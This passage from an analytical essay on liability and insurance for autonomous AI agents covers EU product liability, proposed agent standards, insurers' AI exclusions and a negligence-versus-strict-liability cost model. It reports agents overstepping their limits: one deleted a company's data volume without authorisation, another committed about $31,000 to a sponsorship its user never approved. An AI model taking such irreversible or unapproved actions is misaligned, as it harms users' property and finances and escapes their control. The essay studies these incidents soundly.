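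However, the directive doesn't cover data that people use professionally, so it wouldn't have helped PocketOS or Baude even in Europe. A family whose agent deletes its photos could claim, but a photographer who keeps family pictures and clients' portraits in one archive may have trouble claiming for at least some of them. The victim also may not have a claim if a backup can restore the files at no cost.

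The directive also sensibly exempts free and open-source software that people supply outside any commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gives away an agent is not liable. A company that supplies software for a price, or for personal data that it uses commercially, can be liable. This protects volunteers without treating every free product as a favour. The exemption is much narrower than bailment's lowest tier.

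### Proposed standards for agents

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for the companies that develop AI agents. It has four requirements:

1. The agent must describe any high-risk action and get the user's confirmation first. High-risk actions include irreversible ones and those that commit a lot of money or affect other people.
2. It must show its sources and how uncertain it is when it gives advice that people may rely on.
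3. It must check from time to time that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
4. The company must keep records of its instructions, commands and permissions in a form that nobody can secretly alter.

In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay that, but ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would ask whether the records connect the harmful step with the user's goal, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent asked before taking it. A sponsorship is a way of getting to Davos, so the agent was pursuing Heyneman's goal, but by a means he hadn't approved. The company that let it make such commitments without a spending limit might therefore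 be liable.

The same analysis fits PocketOS fairly well. The agent was trying to fix the test environment, but the means it chose, deletion, was unauthorised. Asking Crane for confirmation might not have helped, though. The agent apparently believed the volume belonged to the test environment, so it could have asked to "delete the test volume", and Crane might have approved. A confirmation request from Railway would have been more useful, because Railway knew what the volume was connected to.

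Yao bases part of this on the rule about independent contractors. If a homeowner hires a builder and doesn't control how the builder works, the homeowner generally isn't liable when the builder injures a neighbour. Heyneman and PocketOS are closer to a case where the builder damages the homeowner's own kitchen, and the rule does little to settle whether the builder has to pay for that. The answer would depend on the ordinary duties in the builder's contract, and AI companies' contracts exclude most of those duties.

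Blanket waivers like Cursor's would carry less weight under Yao's standard. A user who knowingly puts an agent into an autonomous mode may recover less if the warning was specific and proportionate to the risk. But choosing that mode doesn't cover every serious act the agent might take. Missing records would count against the company that controlled them. Yao admits that nobody has tested the standard against court decisions, and that users may come to approve everything out of habit.

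Herbosch thinks existing law can handle most of these cases with some adjustments. He would hold developers responsible for most harms, but expect more of users who understand the risks and can make an informed choice. PocketOS is a software company, so on this view it should have known more about tokens and backups than a family using a personal agent. Crane could reply that Railway never told him what the token could do. So Railway's warnings, or the lack of them, matter more than who benefited from the arrangement.

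In a 2024 RAND report on US tort law, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two colleagues argue that AI developers face a considerable risk of liability under existing law, particularly if they don't follow the industry's leading safety practices. Those practices give developers a practical target, though a less useful one if the whole industry is lax.

Kolt discusses a stricter standard for specialised agents, which would affect Cursor more than the others because it sells a coding tool. But Cursor was running Anthropic's general-purpose model, so a court would have to decide whether the specialised agent was the model or the product built around it.

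All of these proposals depend on how far companies can contract out of them. Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act is the strictest on this point, because users couldn't waive its duty of ordinary prudence. If Congress passed it in that form, an agent's provider would have trouble relying on a clause that puts every risk on the user.

### Insurance without an intruder

A company in PocketOS's position needs insurance to cover its own costs of recovering data and business, and to compensate customers who sue it. Different policies usually cover these two losses, and insurers have recently begun to rewrite both types of policy for AI.

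Salangsang reports that some insurers are excluding AI claims while others are adding cover for them. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, released exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The main one removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that AI causes. Some large insurers want to exclude all claims involving AI from policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. Cyber insurers are adding clauses that expressly cover AI, but the limits on this cover can be low. A policy that pays up to $5 million for other claims might pay at most $500,000 for an AI claim.

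Even that clause might not help PocketOS, because cyber policies generally assume that an outsider broke in, and here the company's own agent used a working token. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording, and that one question is whether an autonomous AI system can count as an attacker. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell separate cover for AI risks, such as a model that performs worse than promised.

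Insurers also worry about many losses at once, since a faulty update to a popular model could delete thousands of customers' files on the same day. Salangsang reports an Aon executive's remark that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. Some policies therefore exclude events that hit many customers together, which are also the events most likely to bankrupt a provider.

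Insurance can make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. Yao suggests charging lower premiums for agents with good safeguards and records. An insurer could, for instance, give a discount to a company that keeps a tested backup outside its agent's reach. The discount would reward the precaution without a court having to decide years later whether the company should have taken it.

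### Would liability make agents more careful?

According to Herbosch, a company that cares only about profit will skip a precaution that costs more than the claims it would prevent.

Suppose an agent performs a million tasks a year and destroys a $5,000 folder in 100 of them. Training it to check before deleting would cost the provider $200,000 a year and prevent 80 of those losses, saving owners $400,000, so the training is worth doing.

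If the provider skips the training, nobody can tell afterwards which 80 folders it would have saved. Courts normally ask whether carelessness more likely than not caused the loss. Here the chance is 80%, so all 100 owners could recover in full. If the training would have prevented only 40 of the losses, none could recover anything. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical cases that compensates patients for a lost chance of getting better. With 80 preventable losses, each owner would get 80% of $5,000, or $4,000, and the total would equal the $400,000 of avoidable harm. The table uses that rule for ordinary negligence and assumes that skipping the training is not grossly negligent.

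| Rule | Provider's cost without the training | Provider's cost with it | Does the training pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 for each loss, as in a contract | $12,000 | $202,400 | No |
| Liability for gross negligence only | $0 | $200,000 | No |
| Liability for ordinary negligence | $400,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability | $500,000 | $300,000 | Yes |

Under the classical tiers, the provider would be liable to free users only for gross negligence, and to paying users for ordinary negligence. Free and paid services often run on the same model, so training a careful agent for subscribers often means training one for everyone. If 40 of the 100 losses fall on subscribers, the provider would owe them $160,000, which is less than the training costs. It would skip the training, and both groups would get a careless agent. Under a uniform standard of ordinary care, the provider would be liable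 for all 100 losses, which would cost it more than the training.

Strict liability has an advantage when courts can't assess a precaution. Suppose the provider could spend another $30,000 on unusual tests that prevent ten of the remaining 20 losses, worth $50,000 in total. Under a negligence rule, the owners would have to show that a careful company would have thought of these tests. If they can't, the provider saves nothing by running them. Under strict liability, it saves $20,000 after paying for the tests. Holt similarly argued that carriers should be strictly liable because their customers couldn't see what happened on the road.

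If providers pay for every lost folder, principals may become less careful, since they have less reason to keep a second copy even when one costs almost nothing. A strict rule could reduce the payment when the principal ignored a cheap and obvious precaution. That would bring back some arguments about care, but they would be about the principal's backups, which are easier to examine than the provider's training.

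A bigger weakness of both rules is that they work only if owners claim. If one owner in five does, skipping the training costs the provider $80,000 under the negligence rule and $100,000 under strict liability. Training would reduce the strict liability figure to $20,000, but it costs $200,000, so the provider would lose money by training under either rule. Contracts make claims less likely. Anthropic's business terms, for example, send disputes to arbitration and bar customers from class actions, in which many people with small losses share the cost of a case. Making it easy to claim might therefore encourage careful training more than replacing ordinary negligence with strict liability would.

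Publicity can also change a company's behaviour. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but apparently no lawsuit followed. Leib reports that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, and Railway changed its software the same week. A company whose customers can move their data elsewhere has good reason to act quickly after such a post, but less reason when an agent deletes one person's holiday photos and few people hear about it.
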